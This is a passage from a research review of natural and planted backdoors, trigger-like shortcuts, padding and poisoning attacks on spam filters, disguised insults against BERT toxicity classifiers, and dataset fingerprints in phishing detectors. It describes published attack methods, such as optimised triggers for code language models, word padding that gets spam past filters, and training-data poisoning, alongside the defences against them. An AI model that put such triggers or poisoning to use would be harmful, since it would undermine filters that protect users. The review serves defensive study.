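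However, a successful trigger isn't necessarily evidence of a bad rule. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that a trigger can be indistinguishable from an ordinary feature of the data. In its example, an attacker adds a small tennis ball to a photograph, and an image classifier labels the photograph "tennis ball". The classifier has missed the main subject, but it has correctly recognised a tennis ball. Similarly, a search for triggers in an email filter might find that "your password has expired" makes the filter predict phishing, even though the filter would be working as intended.

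### Clean models that looked tampered with

The largest test of whether natural backdoors resemble planted ones comes from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Several teams built detectors to tell models with planted triggers, called trojans, from clean models. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) counted the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors wrongly flagged as containing trojans. They found 126 among 1,730 clean models, or 7%. The share was 4 to 14% in nine of the first twelve rounds and 1 to 3% in the other three.

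Reese and colleagues treat these models only as candidates for having natural backdoors, because detectors also make ordinary mistakes. In one round, half of the 36 candidates had been trained on Amazon grocery reviews, one of 11 available datasets. The reviews may have taught the models trigger-like rules, or they may have differed so much from the other datasets that the detectors were unreliable on models trained on them, but nobody examined the reviews to find out.

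Another team searched for triggers directly, in image models that classify traffic signs. They optimised small patches to put on the signs, for clean models and for models with planted trojans. Some patches recreated a planted trigger. The rest worked about equally well on both kinds of model. None of these with the same size and position as the planted triggers succeeded more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. Patches of random noise did much worse than optimised ones, so the optimised patches didn't work simply by covering part of the sign.

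This is fairly good evidence that image models have accidental weaknesses, and that these are weaker than deliberate ones. There is less evidence for language models. Reese and colleagues describe the literature on natural trojans in language models as scarce, and the programme's own study examined models with planted triggers.

### Tracing a trigger back to its data

In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) came closer to identifying a cause. They searched for variable and function names that would change the output of language models that read computer code. When the models were spotting defects, the most effective names made them misjudge 3 to 74% of the tested programs, while planted triggers worked nearly every time. For summarising or repairing code, the names' success rates ranged from about 1 to 22%.

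To see whether the training data was responsible, they calculated how strongly each word in the code went with a target word in the accompanying description:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the share of the code word's occurrences that go with the target, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that share across the vocabulary. They called a word biased if its z was above 3. Unlike the test by Gardner and colleagues, this one doesn't account for how often a word occurs, so a rare word could score highly by chance.

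All six triggers examined for code search and summarisation contained at least one biased word. One of them, "align_FN_loads_sam_filename", moved a piece of code up the results for searches containing "file", to an average position 31% of the way down the list. Without "filename", the code slipped to 41%, while removing unbiased words generally made much less difference. Biased words alone were only slightly more effective than random ones, so the triggers seem to depend on combinations of words.

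Two other findings also suggest that the triggers come from the data. They worked on other models too, and worked best when the models were trained on the same dataset. Changing the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and other training settings had little effect on a trigger for the defect task.

But it's debatable whether these models learned a bad rule. A programmer would also guess that code with a variable called "filename" involves a file. The trigger for making a summary say "read" contained "Read_Read_READ", and each of the other triggers included its target word or a compound of it. These models may be giving too much weight to good evidence. An attacker can exploit this, but it differs from learning that "george" means legitimate mail.

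A natural backdoor's trigger doesn't have to occur in natural text. For example, the search produced the name "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice" to make one model classify defective code as sound. The word "Choice" doesn't appear in that model's fine-tuning data, and "Token" appears in only two of the programs. Chen and colleagues removed words from triggers to see which ones mattered, but they didn't remove the corresponding examples from the training data and retrain the model. They therefore have good evidence that biased words contribute to the triggers, but they haven't traced any trigger to particular training texts.

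A program that optimises a trigger against a model will also tend to find one even if the model has no rule that anyone would recognise. Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026), in *Statistical Adversaries*, avoided this problem by starting from the data. They searched ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, for patterns strongly linked to particular labels, and used statistical controls to exclude links that could have arisen by chance. Adding the remaining patterns to images changed models' predictions in the expected direction. The changes were more targeted than those from generic image corruption and occurred in models with different architectures, which suggests that they came from the dataset rather than a quirk of one model.

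This evidence comes from images, where a program can add a faint pattern to almost any photograph without changing what it depicts. A phrase added to an email is easier to notice and may change the message's meaning. Still, researchers could apply the same approach to an email collection by counting which phrases are associated with legitimate emails, excluding those that chance could explain, and adding the rest to phishing emails. If several detectors trained on that collection then missed more of the phishing emails, the phrases would be good candidates for shortcuts. Their source would be easy to find because the search began with the training emails.

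## Experiments that train on text people wrote to evade filters

Spam filters are useful for testing what evasive text teaches a model because many of them keep learning from incoming mail, including padded spam. Experiments show that training on padded spam can make a filter block more legitimate mail, but can also restore a filter that padding had almost disabled. In nearly all of these experiments, researchers added the padding or misspellings themselves, imitating or copying what real senders do.

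### Padding against a trained filter

*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reviews the evidence that adding innocent words to spam can get it delivered, or can lead a filter trained on it to block legitimate mail. Graham-Cumming also points out that opinions tended to follow commercial interest. Two companies that sold other kinds of filter claimed that adding innocent words defeated Bayesian filters (naive Bayes and its relatives), while a company that sold a Bayesian filter claimed it had little effect.

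The programmer Paul Graham argued in *Plan for Spam FAQ* that padding spam with extra words would rarely get it delivered. His filter used only the fifteen words in each message that most strongly indicated either spam or legitimate mail. A neutral word like "onion" never gets into the fifteen, however often it appears, but "viagra" does. Graham wrote in *Better Bayesian Filtering* that a big block of random text easily fools a filter that counts every word. To beat Graham's filter, a spammer would need words that are much more common in the recipient's legitimate mail than in spam, such as friends' nicknames, and those differ from person to person.

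One of Graham's examples shows how this defence could fail. Someone emailed him his article about spam, and his filter gave it the lowest possible spam score even though it was full of spam words. The article also contained so many words strongly associated with innocent email that they displaced the spam words from the fifteen used to calculate the score. The filter classified that message correctly, but a spammer who knew those innocent words could have used them to evade it.

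In 2004, Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, tested whether spammers could get past filters without such knowledge. They trained two free filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, on 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages. They then added random words from a list of common English words to one very short spam message about removing spyware, producing 1,000 versions for each number of added words. SpamBayes, which can also label a message "unsure", sorted the versions as follows.

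| Common words added | Spam | Unsure | Ham |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 772 | 228 | 0 |
| 50 | 16 | 984 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 57 | 943 |

Random dictionary words also worked against SpamBayes, but evading it took about four times as many words. CRM114 caught every version, and adding common words usually raised its confidence that the message was spam. Wittel and Wu suggest that the padding happened to contain sequences of words that CRM114 associated with spam.

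They added only the original, unpadded message to SpamBayes's training data and ran the test again, and 735 of the 1,000 versions with 100 common words still passed as ham. They did not retrain either filter on padded mail, but recommended that someone study doing so, and in particular its effect on false positives.

Some SpamBayes users doubted the result. Epler (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, looked up 100 common English words in his own filter's records and found that it rated some as very spammy and few as more than slightly innocent. Graham-Cumming mentions another criticism, that the test emails had very little header information, which most Bayesian filters rely on heavily. The experiment used only one base message, so it shows that padding can beat SpamBayes but not how often it would. A filter's ratings of common words also depend on the mail it has learned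 from, which could explain why Epler's filter looked safer.

### Random words in Hotmail's spam

A year later, Lowd and Meek used much more data in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. They used 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users to train a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, which sets the weights of all words jointly. They estimated how many words spammers would need to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

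A spammer with no access to the filter could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 112 words to each message against naive Bayes, or 149 against maximum entropy, choosing words that are much more frequent in news articles or online discussions than in spam. A spammer who could send test messages and see the results needed only 29 words against naive Bayes and 9 against maximum entropy, although finding them took more than 60,000 test messages. Graham argued that innocent words differ from person to person, but those differences do little to protect a large email provider that uses one filter for everybody.

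Random dictionary words had the opposite effect and made messages look more like spam. Adding 132 of them would have raised a message's naive Bayes score by the same amount that the typical blocked spam message scored above the threshold. Lowd and Meek attribute this to the real spam of the time, much of which already contained random words, so the filters had learned to treat such words as weak evidence of spam.

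Of these experiments, this one comes closest to using naturally occurring evasive text, because spammers wrote the padding and users labelled it. What the filter learned was useful because it defeated a common trick. It may also have made the filter more likely to misclassify legitimate messages with an unusual vocabulary, but probably not ordinary ones, because the filter still treated very common English words as slight evidence that a message was legitimate. However, Lowd and Meek didn't train a second filter without the padded spam, so they can't be sure that the padding was responsible.

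### How padding makes innocent words look guilty

Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, tested the harmful side of this lesson. Their argument starts from the probability that a message containing a certain word is spam:

P(spam | word) = P(word | spam) P(spam) / [P(word | spam) P(spam) + P(word | ham) P(ham)]

Padding raises P(word | spam) and doesn't change P(word | ham), so the probability that a message containing the word is spam can only go up. Suppose a word occurs in 10% of ham and 5% of spam, and the two labels are equally common. A message containing the word then has a 33% probability of being spam. Now suppose spammers add 100 words to every message, drawn at random from a list of 1,000 that includes this one. The chance that they add this word is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, so the share of spam containing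 it rises to about 14%. The probability of spam rises to 58%, so the word is now evidence of spam instead of ham, even though every message is labelled correctly.

Stern and colleagues padded spam in this way in the linguists' mailing-list collection described earlier. They added 100 common English words to the body of every spam message and two to the subject line, then trained and tested a naive Bayes filter on the result. Precision, the share of blocked messages that really were spam, fell from 85% to 67%. This implies that the number of blocked legitimate messages rose from about 87 to about 235, out of 2,412. A version of the filter that ignored uninformative words fell from 94% to 84% precision, which implies a rise from about 28 blocked legitimate messages to about 88.

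The filter also caught slightly more spam than before, 100% instead of 99.6%. A spammer who pads messages with common words therefore gets fewer of them delivered once filters have been trained on padded spam. Stern and colleagues compared the attack to a prisoner's dilemma, because it works only if all the big spammers take part, and any one of them would do better by leaving the padding out. They also expected the attack to do much less damage to a filter already trained on plenty of unpadded mail. Mason, a co-author, wrote in *interesting paper* (2008), a message to a SpamBayes mailing list, that he hadn't seen spammers using such attacks.

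Stern and colleagues tested each filter only on the kind of spam it was trained on, padded or clean. They didn't test the filter trained on clean spam against padded spam. This case is important because a filter would face it if someone deleted all the padded messages from its training data while spammers kept sending them.

Deliberate poisoning can do far more damage. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls just 1% of the training messages can make SpamBayes useless. The attacker sends spam containing huge lists of dictionary words, so a filter trained on it treats almost every word as a sign of spam. Ordinary padded spam contains far fewer words, so training on it affects the filter much less.

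Padding can also make a filter let more spam through. Graham-Cumming sent a naive Bayes filter spam messages whose bodies each contained only a random eight-letter word, and let it train on every message. Each one added to the total spam the filter had learned from, which lowered the estimated frequency of every real spam word. It took 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages delivered. He concluded that poisoning is real "but either impractical or defeatable."

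### Retraining on padded spam

Lowd and Meek retrained their filters on padded mail. They set aside 5,000 messages and added words to each spam message among them until it got through or they had added 100 words. The words came from a list of 1,000 that they had found by sending test messages. They then added several copies of the 5,000 messages to the original training data, to give them extra weight, and tested the filters on 5,000 other messages.

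The table shows the change in the amount of spam blocked, compared with the original filter on unpadded spam. One word list took relatively few test messages to find, and the other contained the strongest innocent words.

| Filter and word list | Padded spam, before retraining | Padded spam, after retraining | Unpadded spam, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, quick list | −62.5% | +0.02% | +0.02% |
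| Naive Bayes, strongest words | −87.2% | +1.4% | +1.4% |
| Maximum entropy, quick list | −99.8% | +0.3% | +0.6% |
| Maximum entropy, strongest words | −99.9% | −0.15% | +0.9% |

Retraining undid almost all of the damage, and the filters didn't get worse at catching ordinary spam. Lowd and Meek call the experiment preliminary, and its design was fairly favorable to the filters. The padding in the test and retraining data came from the same list, so a spammer with a new list might have got through again. They also chose the number of copies that gave the best test results. They recommend retraining often, in the hope that filters can learn faster than spammers can find new words.

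Padding ruined precision in Stern and colleagues' experiment but did little harm in Lowd and Meek's. One likely reason is that Lowd and Meek kept their half a million original messages in the training data, while the filter that Stern and colleagues tested was trained without any unpadded spam. Another is how Lowd and Meek measured success. In their main comparisons, they adjusted each filter's threshold so that it blocked 10% of legitimate mail. If they did the same after retraining, the adjustment would have cancelled any general drift towards calling everything spam. It would not have helped individual senders whose messages contained many of the padding words, and Lowd and Meek don't report which legitimate messages the filters blocked.

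### A filter that ignores innocent words

Retraining has to be repeated whenever spammers change their padding. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, tried to remove the weakness altogether by building a classifier in which no word can count as evidence of innocence. It adds up a weight for each word present and blocks the message if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ |b|, with every wᵢ ≥ 0

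Here xᵢ is 1 if word i is in the message and 0 if it isn't, and |b| is a threshold that the filter learns. During training, the program sets any negative weight to zero, so adding words to a message can never lower its score.

The researchers trained the non-negative filter and an ordinary one on two public email collections from TREC, a US programme for testing text-search and filtering systems. The 2006 collection has 37,822 emails and the 2007 one has 75,419. About two-thirds of the emails in each are spam. An attacker who could see the ordinary filter's weights got every spam message past it by adding seven words per message in the 2006 collection and four in the 2007 one, but adding words never got spam past the non-negative filter.

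| Collection and filter | Accuracy without an attack | Precision | Share of spam caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, ordinary | 96.5% | 97.4% | 99.3% |
| 2006, non-negative | 82.6% | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| 2007, ordinary | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2007, non-negative | 93.6% | 96.2% | 94.0% |

If the test emails had the same mix of spam and ham as the full collections, the non-negative filter blocked about 15% of legitimate mail in 2006 and 7% in 2007, which few people would accept in their inbox. Fleshman and colleagues suggest using an ordinary model normally and switching to the non-negative one when an attack seems to be under way.

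The design would also stop a filter from learning the rule that worries Bobe and colleagues, that "forward this" is a sign of legitimate mail, but it wouldn't prevent the opposite error. If padded spam makes "Commons" look like a sign of spam, the filter can give the word a positive weight, which the harmless words in a parliamentary newsletter can't offset. Fleshman and colleagues didn't test their filter on poisoned training data, but in principle such data could harm it more than it would an ordinary filter.

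Newer filters are still vulnerable to altered text. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, trained six kinds of neural network on old email collections, including Enron. All six classified at least 97% of unaltered Enron emails correctly. When the researchers replaced telling words with a marker for an unknown word, accuracy fell to between 55% and 89%, but replacing them with synonyms had little effect. Adding a legitimate sentence to spam, the attack most like padding, lowered accuracy by up to about 7 percentage points for five of the networks. The published figures for the sixth are inconsistent. The researchers assumed an attacker who could find out how the filter scored individual words, which most spammers can't do. They didn't retrain the networks on the altered emails.

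### Training on disguised insults

People who post abuse online also write to evade filters, usually by misspelling the offensive word. Le and colleagues collected more than 600,000 such spellings from about 18 million texts. Their program, ANTHRO, gives each word a code based on its sound and treats characters that look alike, such as "o" and "0", as the same. It then groups words that share a code and differ by only a few letters. Given "democrats", it can find "demokRATs".

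To test whether these spellings are useful for training, they collected a separate set from 34 million comments on news sites. They used this set to disguise words in labelled training texts, added an equal number of disguised copies to the originals, and fine-tuned BERT on the combined texts. They then attacked this model and an ordinary BERT classifier with ANTHRO's spellings, taking 200 texts at a time from each of three datasets. An attack succeeded if it made the model classify an abusive text as harmless.

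| Dataset | Ordinary BERT fooled | BERT trained on human spellings fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 72% | 41% |
| Hate speech | 82% | 30% |
| Cyberbullying | 71% | 35% |

The training helped less when the attacker could also use misspellings generated by TextBugger, the program that imitates typing errors. It lowered the attack's success rate from 82% to 72% on toxic comments and from 88% to 67% on cyberbullying. Human-written spellings are therefore not a complete substitute for machine-made ones. Le and colleagues didn't train a comparable model on TextBugger's misspellings alone, so we can't tell from their results which kind is better training material.

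They also compared the trained BERT with Perspective, a toxic comment detector from Google and its sister company Jigsaw that many publishers use. On 200 toxic comments, Perspective's score fell from 95% to 82% as the share of disguised words rose to half. The trained BERT's score stayed fairly steady and was 3 to 14% higher than Perspective's on disguised text. The researchers call this score precision, but every comment was toxic, so it is presumably the share that each model identified as toxic. The test included no harmless comments, so a model that had learned to label any odd spelling toxic would have done very well.

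The program chose where to put the spellings, so these too were not disguised insults exactly as people had posted them. Ye, Le and Lee (2023) used a similar method to build *NoisyHate*, a public test set, and then asked people to check the results. In each toxic comment, they replaced the word that most affected a BERT classifier's output with an altered spelling that people had used online. They dropped candidates in which workers couldn't find the altered word or thought the spelling unconvincing, which left 1,339 of 2,120.

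When a single word was disguised, the share of comments that Perspective recognised as toxic fell from 81% to 67%. BERT recognised only 56% of the disguised comments. RoBERTa did best on the original comments, at 92%, but worse than BERT on the disguised ones. *NoisyHate* is only a test set, and Ye and colleagues didn't train any models on it.

Ye and colleagues did find that Perspective had become better at handling machine-made disguises from earlier research. A comment containing "idiiot" originally had a toxicity score of 0.20, which rose to 0.88 in 2022. They credit defences that Perspective's developers had added, though nobody outside the company knows whether those included training on misspellings.

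An alternative to training on disguised words is to correct them first. The best of four spelling correctors restored 76% of the words in *NoisyHate*, and one based on a neural network restored only 58%. Correction can also remove the insult a classifier is meant to detect, as when "democRATs" becomes "democrats".

*Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) includes large language models and introduces KOTOX, a dataset made by applying rules for disguising Korean text to both toxic and neutral sentences. Fine-tuning on it made models better at recognising disguised toxic text without making them worse on ordinary text. Because the disguises follow rules, the experiment is only indirect evidence about text that people wrote, but it supports the main result from BERT.

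Disguising neutral sentences as well as toxic ones is a sensible precaution. If only toxic sentences had strange spellings, a model could learn to treat strange spelling as a sign of toxicity, and would then flag harmless jokes and typing errors. When both labels include disguised sentences, the model has to rely on the sentence's meaning. Developers of prompt-injection detectors add harmless text that resembles attacks to their training data for much the same reason.

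### The cost of deleting evasive text

Lowd and Meek's results suggest how the data filtering that Bobe and colleagues recommend could leave spam filters vulnerable to padded spam. Before retraining, Lowd and Meek's filters had not been trained on spam padded with those particular words, roughly as if developers had deleted such messages from the training data. Padding got at least 62% of the previously blocked spam through. The filters recovered only after training on the kind of text that a strict cleaning rule would remove.

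A developer who worries that a filter will learn to treat innocent words as signs of spam can keep the padded spam and add more legitimate mail that uses the same words. The developer can also strip the hidden text from each spam message, if the filter will do the same to incoming mail. Both options keep the offer, the link and the other parts of the message that a filter needs to learn from.

The text's value also depends on its age and variety, so deleting duplicates and outdated tricks would lose much less of that value than deleting everything that looks evasive.

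## Tests on email from another source or another year

Deleting text from a training set helps only if the model learns something from that text that fails on other mail. Randomly splitting one dataset into training and test sets can't show whether this happens, because both sets contain the same cues. Copies of one scam template can also end up in both sets, and *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026) warns that this inflates every score.

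The remedy is to train on one collection and test on another, or train on one period and test on a later one. Researchers with several collections can also test on each in turn after training on the rest. Bobe and colleagues published no such test of their Enron-only or combined models, but others have tested similar detectors this way.

### Five spam collections

In *A review of spam email detection*, Jáñez-Martino, Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) trained four spam filters on each of five public datasets and tested them on the others. The datasets were Ling-Spam (the linguists' mailing list), SpamAssassin, Enron-Spam, TREC 2007 and CSDMC, a 2010 competition dataset. Two filters used naive Bayes and two used a support vector machine (SVM), which fits the boundary that best separates the labels. One filter of each type used plain word counts, and the other used TF-IDF, which gives more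 weight to words that are rare in the rest of the collection.

All 20 filters correctly classified more than 95% of held-out emails from their own dataset. The table shows the accuracy of naive Bayes with TF-IDF on every combination.

| Trained on | Ling-Spam | SpamAssassin | Enron-Spam | TREC 2007 | CSDMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-Spam (2000) | 99% | 75% | 82% | 75% | 75% |
| SpamAssassin (2002–2006) | 87% | 97% | 76% | 76% | 89% |
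| Enron-Spam (2006) | 92% | 64% | 98% | 82% | 71% |
| TREC 2007 | 94% | 84% | 84% | 97% | 86% |
| CSDMC (2010) | 51% | 94% | 72% | 77% | 96% |

The paper's headline error rate of 48.81% comes from the filter trained on CSDMC and tested on Ling-Spam, although the paper's discussion swaps the training and test sets. Naive Bayes with plain word counts did worse on the same pair, getting 67% wrong. Calling every Ling-Spam email legitimate would have produced an error rate of only 17%.

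According to the published false positive rates, the filter with the 48.81% error rate flagged 56% of Ling-Spam's legitimate emails, or about 1,360 messages. That leaves only about 50 errors among the 481 spam messages, so new spam tactics can't explain the failure. Nearly all the errors were ordinary emails between linguists that the filter mistook for spam.

Four filters trained on Enron-Spam made similar mistakes on SpamAssassin, flagging 41 to 50% of the legitimate mail and missing about 10 to 16% of the spam. This counts somewhat against the idea that chain letters in Enron teach detectors to treat requests to forward a message as a sign of legitimate mail, because a filter with that fault should let too much spam through, and these mainly flagged too much legitimate mail. However, they are much simpler than the language models that Bobe and colleagues trained, and some of SpamAssassin's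 legitimate mail is newsletters, which can look a lot like advertising.

The age of the mail seems to matter less than its source. Filters trained on either SpamAssassin or CSDMC did well on the other, and an SVM trained on CSDMC classified up to 98.6% of SpamAssassin emails correctly. The emails are years apart, but both collections took messages from public forums, and they may share some messages. The researchers removed SpamAssassin emails from Enron-Spam before testing, but they don't mention a similar check on CSDMC.

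They also tested the filters on spam that one person had received in 2010 and 2018. All four filters trained on TREC 2007 caught more of the 2018 spam than of the 2010 spam. But this test contained only spam, so a filter that flagged almost everything would also have scored well. The SVM with TF-IDF caught 86% of the 2010 spam and 97% of the 2018 spam, but it also flagged 27 to 74% of the legitimate mail in the other four datasets.

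The same limitation applies to an encouraging result from text messages. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a BERT model caught 910 of 913 scam messages from a separate collection published in 2024. The collection had no legitimate messages, and its scams closely resembled the spam in the training data, which also extended to 2024.

### TREC 2005 and TREC 2007

Two collections from the same organisers can differ a lot. The ham in TREC 2005 comes largely from Enron, while most of the mail in TREC 2007 comes from a university server. The share of spam also rises from about 57% to 67%.

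The change in the share of spam is a fairly small problem. A naive Bayes filter trained on the 2005 collection starts with log-odds of 0.28 in favour of spam, before it processes any words, while the correct starting value for the 2007 collection is 0.69. The difference of about 0.4 is less than a fifth of the 2.3 that "forward this" contributed in the earlier example. A filter that has learned to recognise ham by Enron's vocabulary could be off by much more than 0.4 on university mail.

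Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020, *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*) trained models on the 2005 collection and tested them on the 2007 one. Their methods and the existing ones they compared them with misclassified 25 to 41% of the emails. A model trained on labelled 2007 mail misclassified only 0.6%, so the 2007 emails aren't hard to classify. But this comparison exaggerates the effect of changing collections, because the models that did badly had labelled spam from 2005 and unlabelled mail, but no labelled ham.

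### Small language models on unfamiliar datasets

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned small language models on explanations as well as labels, then ran cross-dataset tests comparing them with conventional classifiers, including an SVM and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. The table shows the accuracy of models trained on SpamAssassin.

| Model | SpamAssassin | Ling-Spam | Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
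| Phi-4-mini | 96.8% | 97.2% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.3% | 97.8% | 87.8% |
| SVM | 96.7% | 93.8% | 71.6% |
| XGBoost | 95.3% | 92.4% | 64.4% |

You could hardly predict the differences in the last column from the first. The SVM and Phi-4-mini were practically tied on SpamAssassin, but the SVM made about three times as many mistakes as Phi-4-mini on Enron.

The contrast was even clearer after training on CEAS_08, a spam collection from 2008. XGBoost classified 99.7% of held-out CEAS_08 emails correctly but only 83.6% of Ling-Spam emails, about what it would have scored by labeling every email legitimate. Phi-4-mini did worse on CEAS_08, at 91.7%, but scored above 85% on all the other datasets.

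One explanation is that XGBoost relied on quirks of CEAS_08, while the language models relied more on the requests in the emails. Training on explanations may have directed them towards better evidence. They had also been pretrained on a huge amount of other text, possibly including the Enron emails, which have been public for years. Lin and colleagues didn't run the cross-dataset tests on models fine-tuned without explanations, so it's unclear how much the explanations contributed.

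These results count against a general claim that fine-tuned language models fail on mail from new sources. But the tests used old public collections, and a drop from 96.8% to 90.8% still means nearly three times as many errors.

### When the source gives away the label

The word weights in some trained detectors show that they rely on words specific to one corpus. Chakravorty, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Phishing Email Detection Using Machine Learning and NLP*, trained a logistic regression model, which adds up a weight for each word, on about 54,000 emails from three datasets. It classified 95.4% of emails correctly on a random split. The two words with the strongest weights towards "legitimate" were "enron" (−5.42) and "vince" (−4.87). "Houston", where Enron had its headquarters, had a weight of −3.41.

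The model multiplies each word's weight by its TF-IDF value in the email. If that value is 0.3 for "enron", the word lowers the log-odds of phishing by about 1.6, which divides the odds by about five. Honest companies other than Enron don't get this reduction, but a scammer could get it by mentioning Enron. Chakravorty and colleagues point out this problem and suggest filtering out such vocabulary.

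Their list also gives "attach" a weight of −3.67, which counts towards legitimate mail. This bears on lookalike text, since Bobe and colleagues had worried about related phrases such as "see the attachment". But office workers often send each other attachments, so the association likely comes from ordinary office mail throughout the collection rather than a few odd messages. Deleting the 4% of Enron emails that looked suspicious to an auditor would probably leave most of it in place.

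The problem is worse when all the legitimate email comes from one collection and all the phishing from another. Kuikel, Piplai and Aggarwal (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability*, used 2,500 legitimate emails from Enron and 2,500 phishing emails from Nazario, a public archive. They chose phishing from 2015 to 2024 to capture recent tactics. The label therefore coincides with both the source and the period, so a model can classify the emails correctly by distinguishing Enron from Nazario, or 2001 from 2020, without using any features specific to phishing.

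Suppose an Enron email can reveal its origin by naming the company, by mentioning a colleague or a place in Texas, or by including a date from around 2001. Suppose also that each of these cues appears independently in 75% of the Enron emails and in none of the phishing. (These numbers are invented.) The share of Enron emails with at least one cue is then

1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98.4%

A classifier that calls an email legitimate if it contains any of the cues, and phishing otherwise, would correctly label 98.4% of the legitimate email and all of the phishing, for an accuracy of 99.2%. At another company, where no legitimate email contains the cues, it would label everything as phishing, and its accuracy on an equal mix of legitimate and phishing email would drop to 50%.

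BERT, the best model Kuikel and colleagues trained, classified 98.55% of its validation emails correctly. It could have used such a rule, but the score doesn't prove that it did. The models' input also included the sender, and an Enron employee's address normally contains the company's name.

Studies often pair Enron with Nazario, and *MeAJOR Corpus* (Mendes, Maia and Praça, 2025) describes several that do. In one, Zhang and colleagues reported 99.97% accuracy on a collection in which Enron supplied about 94% of the legitimate emails from named sources. Mendes and colleagues warn that this reliance on Enron might introduce bias. Their own dataset pools five collections, but two of them, Nazario and a set of Nigerian fraud letters, contain only malicious mail, so a model can still label emails from either one correctly just by recognising the source.

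20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts to online discussion groups, has the same problem. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, trained a classifier to separate posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It got 94% of held-out posts right, but an explanation of its predictions showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Deleting the headers didn't fully solve the problem, because the names of frequent posters also identified the group.

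Email collections are just as easy to recognise. In *The Fragility of Phishing Detection Models*, Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan (2026) trained classifiers to name which of six collections an email came from, and the classifiers were right 97 to 98% of the time. The emails therefore contain cues to their source that a phishing detector could use. The researchers also examined the phishing detectors' most important features and masked some of them, and found that the detectors relied partly on collection names, dates, headers and web domains.

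### Separating the causes of a lower score

A detector can score worse on a second dataset because the attacks have changed, because someone labelled the emails by a different rule, or because the detector learned a shortcut. Often more than one of these is true.

If spammers change their attacks, a filter should err mainly by missing spam. When Jáñez-Martino and colleagues tested the SpamAssassin-trained filter from their table on TREC 2007, it missed about a third of the spam but flagged 7% of the ham. Images might partly explain the missed spam, since 18% of the TREC 2007 emails had an image attached, compared with under 1% in SpamAssassin. But the filter missed a similar share of the spam in CSDMC, where images are also rare. A cleaner test would be to train a filter on one server's mail and test it on the same server's mail from a year later, with the same people applying the same labels.

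Different labelling rules can make a correct prediction look wrong. *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* describes a pool of seven old email collections in which the positive label means spam, not phishing. A phishing detector trained on that pool without correction would learn to label advertisements as phishing. Chakravorty and colleagues may have had this problem. Their models gave an invented advertisement for a weekend sale a more than 90% chance of being phishing. They count this as a mistake, but words such as "medication" were among the model's strongest signs of phishing, which suggests that the training data labelled ordinary drug spam as phishing. Having the same people relabel a sample from both the training and test datasets would show how much of a drop in performance comes from different labelling rules.

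Researchers can isolate shortcuts by masking the suspected words, retraining the model and testing it on another source. If the words merely marked the source, the score on the original dataset should fall, while the score on the new source should stay the same or rise. Hamid, Jha and Rahimi (2026), in *Social Engineering Attack Detection in Corporate Communications*, tried a similar test on six collections. Their models' inputs were how much of each email fell into categories such as urgency, greed and technical discussion, rather than individual words. They removed three categories they suspected of marking the source, and measured the chance that the model ranks a random malicious email above a random legitimate one.

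Removing the three categories lowered this figure from 0.82 to about 0.75 on a random split, but the average on sources left out of training stayed at 0.71. The categories therefore seem to have helped mainly with collections seen in training. The effect varied widely among the left-out sources, however. Removing the categories raised the figure from 0.62 to 0.70 on Enron and from 0.75 to 0.84 on Ling-Spam, but lowered it from 0.80 to 0.62 on CEAS_08, where at least one of the categories was apparently useful evidence.

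Masking also depends on guessing which words identify the source. Someone who removes "enron" may leave "houston", the names of gas pipelines and the tone of office mail. Hamid and colleagues acknowledge that their remaining categories may still identify the source. Words such as "risk", "problem" and "department" made the model more likely to classify an email as legitimate, probably because office workers use them so often. That may be one reason the model caught only 29% of the Nazario phishing when they left that collection out of training, since phishing often imitates a warning from a bank or an IT department.

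Balancing the sources avoids the need to guess. If every source contributes the same proportion of malicious and legitimate mail, then

P(malicious | source) = P(malicious)

and knowing the source no longer helps to predict the label. Nobody can do this with Enron ham and Nazario phishing alone, because each source has only one label. Enron-Spam looks balanced, but its ham came from six employees and its spam mostly from elsewhere, so the source has to mean the mailbox rather than the name of the dataset. TREC 2007 is better in this respect, because its ham and spam arrived at the same server, although some of the accounts were decoys set up to attract spam.

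Fingerprints are a serious alternative to adversarial text as an explanation for why detectors fail on new mail. They can appear in most of the ham, whereas the auditor that Bobe and colleagues used flagged under 4% of Enron emails. Trained models also give fingerprints large weights. Reliance on fingerprints would also produce the errors that Enron-trained filters made on SpamAssassin, where they marked legitimate mail from strangers as spam.

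Loose terminology makes the two explanations easier to confuse. In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, Tang and Li (2025) trained BERT and GPT-2 on one dataset, tested them on another, and called this a simulation of data poisoning. They concluded that the models are susceptible to such attacks, although nobody had tampered with the training data.

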